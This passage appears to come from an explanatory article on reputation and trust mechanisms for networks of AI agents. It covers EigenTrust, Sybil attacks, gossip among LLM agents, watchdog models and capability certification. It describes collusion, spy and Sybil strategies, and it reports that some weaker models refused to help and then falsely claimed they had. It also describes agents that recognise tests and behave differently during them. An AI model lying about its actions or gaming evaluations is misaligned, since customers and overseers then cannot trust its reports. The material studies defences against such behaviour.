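Scores appear on both sides of the formula, so the algorithm starts with guessed scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. Suppose Planner has had seven good jobs and one bad one with Buyer, and three good and one bad with Finder. Subtracting bad jobs from good gives 6 for Buyer and 2 for Finder. Planner divides each by their total of 8, so it rates Buyer 0.75 and Finder 0.25. Buyer rates Planner 0.75 and Finder 0.25, and Finder rates the other two 0.5 each. Planner is the only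 pre-trusted agent, and a is 0.2.

| Round | Planner | Buyer | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Final | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

In the first round, only Planner's ratings count, so Buyer's score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In the second round, Planner's score is 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) + 0.2 = 0.64. After ten rounds, every score is within 0.01 of its final value.

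Each agent's final score is also the share of visits it would receive in the long run from an inspector who walks from agent to agent. Four times out of five, the inspector moves to an agent picked at random, weighted by the current agent's ratings. One time in five, the inspector returns to Planner.

An agent that computed its own score could lie about it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have several other agents compute each agent's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. A hash function assigns these agents, so none of them can choose whose score to compute.

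The scores are only relative. They always add up to 1, so three careless agents could have the same scores as three excellent ones. A rating of 0 is also ambiguous, because an agent gives it both to strangers and to agents that have served it badly.

### A group that praises itself

Suppose Finder's operator launches a Sybil attack with nine false identities. Finder gives all its ratings to them, and they give all of theirs to Finder. An inspector who reaches this group can never leave it by following ratings. If a were 0, the group would end up with all the trust in the network, even though Planner and Buyer each give it only a quarter of their ratings.

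The pre-trusted share lets the inspector escape, because one step in five leads back to Planner. If h is the share of their ratings that honest agents give the group, the group's total score S satisfies S = (1 − a)(h(1 − S) + S), which gives

S = (1 − a)h / (a + (1 − a)h)

With a = 0.2 and h = 0.25, the group's total is 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of false identities, so nine thousand would give the group no higher a total than nine. But the attack still raises Finder's own score from 0.17 to 0.28 and lowers Buyer's from 0.35 to 0.19, so Finder now outranks Buyer. Raising a to 0.5 would reduce the group's total to 0.2, but the scores would then depend much more on Planner's own opinions. A group that honest agents seldom rate well gains little even when a = 0.2. If h = 0.01, its total is about 0.04.

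This helps explain why EigenTrust did well in its first tests, where colluding attackers always sent fake files and received almost no good ratings from honest users. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of users were such attackers. About 87% of downloads were fake when users chose sources at random, and about 10% were fake when they used EigenTrust's scores. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest users' mistakes.

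Ratings can make attacks more successful when no members are trusted in advance. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulated a colluding group whose attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time when customers chose providers at random. EigenTrust cut this to 3.9% with pre-trusted agents but raised it to 23.0% without them.

Attackers can also earn good ratings from honest agents. In Kamvar and colleagues' tests, attackers who sent genuine files half the time did the most damage, making 28% of all downloads fake. Attackers could send fewer genuine files by dividing the work. Some acted as spies, who sent only genuine files but gave all their ratings to accomplices who sent only fakes. With spies, attackers had to send about 400 genuine files to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker sent both kinds. The spies went undetected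 because EigenTrust is based on the assumption that agents who do good work also give honest ratings.

EigenTrust also offers no protection against a member who sends a virus once in every hundred downloads. Finder could similarly give honest advice on 99 cheap purchases and lie about the expensive one.

### Scores from one agent's viewpoint

Traupman calls a reputation function symmetric if renaming the agents doesn't change their reputations, which means that only the pattern of ratings matters. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks.

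If Finder's operator creates a false Planner, a false Buyer and a false Finder that rate one another exactly as the real ones do, the network consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function must then give the false Planner the same score as the real one. EigenTrust avoids this problem because it names Planner as pre-trusted, so the inspector never reaches the false half and all three copies score 0.

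Another way to break the symmetry is to compute reputations from the viewpoint of whoever is asking. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which reputations computed this way resist Sybil attacks. A common example treats each rating as a pipe and measures how much trust can flow from the asker to another agent. If the pipe widths are the earlier differences (6 from Planner to Buyer, 2 from Planner to Finder and 2 from Buyer to Finder), then when Planner asks, 2 units reach Finder directly and 2 more through Buyer, so Finder's score is 4. Finder's false identities can praise one another without limit, but trust can reach them only through Finder, so none of them can score more than 4.

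But a thousand false identities can score 4 each. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out that this scheme keeps any single false identity from outranking its owner but doesn't limit what the false identities gain together. If Planner gave every agent with a score of 4 a $4 advance, Finder's operator could collect $4,000. The researchers therefore consider the ratio of the false identities' total gain to the attacker's total contribution. They look for schemes in which this ratio stays finite, so that anyone who wants unlimited work from others has to do unlimited work too.

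The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* also limits the harm each malicious user can do, and the burden it places on honest users doesn't depend on the size of the network. But the limit is per user, so an attacker with a thousand identities could still do up to a thousand times as much harm.

When scores depend on who is asking, Planner and the Bank agent may rank Finder differently, so no registry can publish one score that suits every agent. A more serious drawback is that an excellent agent scores 0 if no chain of ratings connects it to the asker.

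Every honest newcomer starts with a score of 0, so EigenTrust reserves 10% of requests for agents with that score to let them earn their first ratings. An attacker can exploit this by creating thousands of identities and discarding each one after it sends a single fake file. These false newcomers also crowd out the honest ones, which almost never get a turn. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making identities harder to create, for example by requiring a puzzle that only people can solve. Such a puzzle would exclude honest AI agents too, so a deposit would be more suitable, as would SAGA's requirement that a verified person register each agent.

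### Gossip between selfish agents

Language-model agents can describe one another's conduct in words instead of numbers. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether such gossip gives selfish agents a reason to help strangers. In their system, ALIGN, each agent tells the whole group how its partner behaved, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Before acting, an agent considers this public record and its own experience.

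The main test was a donation game. In each round, the game pairs agents at random, and one of each pair may give up c to give the other a larger benefit b. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners. They never meet again, so a recipient can't return a favour and can only tell the other agents about it.

Gossip makes helping worthwhile if agents help only those who have never refused to help. An agent that helps pays c now and receives b in the next round, when it is the recipient. If it values a dollar in the next round at γ dollars today, helping is worthwhile when γb ≥ c. With a cost of $1 and a benefit of $5, γ must be at least 0.2, and the main experiments used 0.99. The game must also have no known end. Nobody has a reason to help in a known last round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even without a known end, agents could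 all ignore the gossip and refuse to help, so the theory allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

Zhu and colleagues ran the endless version with eight models and measured how often donors helped:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
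| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These are averages over only five runs, and the last three models' results with gossip varied widely between runs. The improvement is still hard to doubt, since six of the eight models never helped anyone without gossip. When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some chat models still helped.

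Later tests included agents that abused the system. In one test, an agent always refused to help and sent no messages, and the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another, two colluding agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. An agent that has met the first liar knows that the second is praising the first falsely, and can discount the second's other reports.

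In a third test, donors could report on themselves. Strong reasoning models stayed mostly honest and cooperative. Some weaker models refused to help and then claimed they had, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

Cooperation fell sharply when agents could send only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning, instead of gossiping in words. Several models still did worse than with full gossip even after the researchers told them that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad.

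A determined attacker could create far more than two liars. An agent with little experience of its own would find it much harder to dismiss the same story from hundreds of fake identities.

### Watchdogs and second-hand reports

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system that uses a fixed rule to decide which reports to believe. RAPS borrows from ad-hoc networks, in which devices join, leave and relay one another's messages. Each agent specifies the kinds of message it should receive, and the system delivers messages that match. Each agent also has a watchdog, a language model that checks incoming messages for errors and misuse of tools.

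The watchdog keeps two counts for every other agent, x for bad messages and y for good ones. Both start at 1. After each message, it multiplies both counts by a number λ of at most 1, then adds 1 to the matching count. Its estimate that the next message will be bad is x/(x + y). With λ = 0.9, two bad answers from Finder would raise Planner's estimate from 0.5 to 0.77, and a good one would then lower it to 0.59. Old evidence gradually loses weight, so the estimate can follow an agent whose behaviour changes.

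To learn faster, the watchdog can ask other agents for their counts. It divides the gap between each agent's estimate and its own by their combined uncertainty, and treats the report as suspect if the result is above a threshold. Suppose Planner's counts for Finder are 8 bad and 2 good, while an accomplice of Finder's reports 2 bad and 8 good. The gap is about 3.5 times the combined uncertainty, so with a threshold of 2, Planner treats the report as suspect and trusts the accomplice less in future. Planner gives the reports it accepts less weight than its own observations.

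The rule gives little protection to the agents that most need advice. If Planner had never dealt with Finder, its counts would be 1 and 1, and the same false report would lie only about one unit of uncertainty away, so Planner would accept it. A spy could also report honestly until Planner trusted it and then lie, because RAPS accepts reports from trusted witnesses even when they fail the test.

Li and colleagues tested the system on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. They instructed some of the agents to give misleading arguments, and measured the share of questions the group answered correctly:

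| Truthful agents | Misleading agents | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

When three of the five agents were misleading, seven other ways of organising the group scored between 15% and 32%. RAPS could withstand a dishonest majority because a watchdog judges each message by its content instead of counting votes.

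But the watchdogs ran on the same model as the agents, and that model answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on its own. A watchdog could often detect a misleading argument because it could already answer the question correctly. It would have much more trouble with questions the model gets wrong.

### A market for lemons

Agents may have little reason to be good at their work if customers can't recognise quality. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies an argument the economist George Akerlof made in 1970. Buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average gets worse and the price falls further.

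Suppose half of all price-comparison agents are right 92% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Their Agent Cards list the same skill, so customers expect the average accuracy, 73.5%. If customers would pay $92 a month for an agent they knew to be good and $55 for one they knew to be poor, they will pay $73.50 for any agent. An operator that switches to a cheaper, less accurate model saves money and loses no income, because one agent hardly affects the average. The other operators have the same incentive, and as they switch too, average accuracy falls towards 55% and the monthly payment towards $55.

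This can happen without dishonesty. Language models assess their own ability poorly, so an operator may unknowingly publish an exaggerated claim about what its agent can do. A wrong answer can also look like a right one, with no error message or delay to warn the customer.

Mittal proposes three remedies, which would work alongside A2A:

- Evidence. The card would state how accurate the agent is, on which test, how many samples the test had, which version of the agent took it and when the claim expires.
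- Test tasks. A customer gives the agent a task whose answer the customer already knows, or an independent attester runs the test and signs the result.
- Memory. Customers record how each job turned out and share the results, much as in EigenTrust.

These remedies work only if overclaiming costs more than it gains. In the example, a poor agent that passes for a good one gains g = $92 − $55 = $37 a month. Suppose a certificate that lasts a month costs a good agent c_H and a poor agent c_H + c. Overclaiming loses money if c_H + c > g, and good agents will buy the certificate only if c_H ≤ g. If the certificate is free for good agents, the two conditions reduce to c > g.

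A test can create this difference in cost. Suppose the test requires an agent to get five tasks right in a row and costs $2 per attempt. A good agent passes 66% of the time (0.92⁵), so it needs about 1.5 attempts on average and spends $3. A poor agent passes 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so it needs about 20 attempts and spends $40, which is more than the $37 it would gain by overclaiming. At $1 per attempt, it would spend only $20, and overclaiming would be profitable.

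As with audits of a registry, the test fails if the agent can recognise it. Finder's operator could then use an expensive model for test tasks and a cheap one for all other tasks. For some work, customers can't know the answer in advance, and Mittal accepts that the problem may have no solution in those cases.

Overclaiming also has a future cost if other agents remember it. If p is the chance of detection in each period and δ is the value today of a dollar earned one period later, an overclaimer stands to lose roughly δpg/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, that is 1.8 times g, or about $67, which would be enough by itself to deter overclaiming. But this holds only if the agent keeps its name. An operator that can discard a ruined name and register a new one loses only the difference between what the old name was worth and what a new one is worth.

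Customers also have to trust the attester. Mittal proposes that the attester publish the test and a full transcript so that others can repeat the test. It would also post a deposit, which it would forfeit if a repeat exposed an inflated result. A public log, like those for website certificates, could hold the transcripts. Customers could compare an attester's predictions with their own results and ignore an attester that is regularly too generous. An agent and its attester could still profit from collusion for a while, and repeating a test wouldn't reveal that the attester had chosen unusually easy tasks.

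The paper is an analysis and reports no new measurements. Mittal's simulation assigns each provider a reliability of 0.55 or 0.92 instead of querying a language model. The simulated market behaves as the equations predict, with quality collapsing unless c exceeds g. How high c would have to be in a real market is unknown.

### Chains of agents and shared mistakes

Small error rates add up when agents pass work along. Mittal gives the example of three agents in a row that are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85³). A check that caught half the errors at each step would raise each agent's effective reliability to 92.5% and the chain's to about 79%.

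Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, so their errors are often not independent. This overlap can make a chain of agents more reliable. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, the chain is right 85% of the time when they all fail on exactly the same tasks, but only 55% of the time when their failures never coincide.

Having one agent check another is less useful when they share errors. If two agents are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only about 2% of the time, so the second agent catches most of the first one's mistakes, but it catches none if they make the same mistakes. A majority vote among three such independent agents would be right about 94% of the time, while three copies of one model that failed on the same tasks would be right only 85% of the time.

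Reputation has the same weakness, because customers that run on the same model as Finder may accept its wrong answers and give it good ratings in good faith. Pre-trusted agents and rules against Sybil attacks don't help, because the raters aren't lying. Planner needs some ratings based on outside evidence, such as the price a shop actually charged.

### When the agent or the task changes

An agent's good record in one kind of work may be a poor guide to its work in another. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that worked on five topics. Attackers earned good ratings for writing code, then did bad security reviews. With a single EigenTrust score for all topics, 37.6% of attacks succeeded, even with pre-trusted agents. Only 21.8% succeeded when customers chose agents at random, and separate scores for each topic gave almost the same result, 21.6%.

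The researchers' own design lowered the share of attacks that succeeded to 2.9%. It keeps separate scores but lets a limited amount of reputation pass between similar topics, and it confiscates an agent's deposit when someone proves fraud. This penalty was the main protection, since 33.3% of attacks succeeded without it. The simulation assumed that customers could prove fraud. The design also had a false-positive rate of 55%, and Zhang and colleagues don't consider it ready for use.

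An agent can also change while its name and its work stay the same. If Finder's operator replaces the model, the old ratings describe an agent that no longer exists. Mittal proposes that a version change should cancel earlier evidence, but this requires the operator to announce the change. Zhang and colleagues propose tying the agent's identity to a hash of its code and settings, which can include its model and instructions. Each update would add a new hash to a chain, so customers could see when the agent had changed. In their prototype, an agent took around 40 seconds to prove that it was running the registered version, and others could check the proof in less than a tenth of a second. However, an operator that rents its model from another company usually can't compute a hash of that model, and may not learn that the model has changed until its customers' ratings fall.
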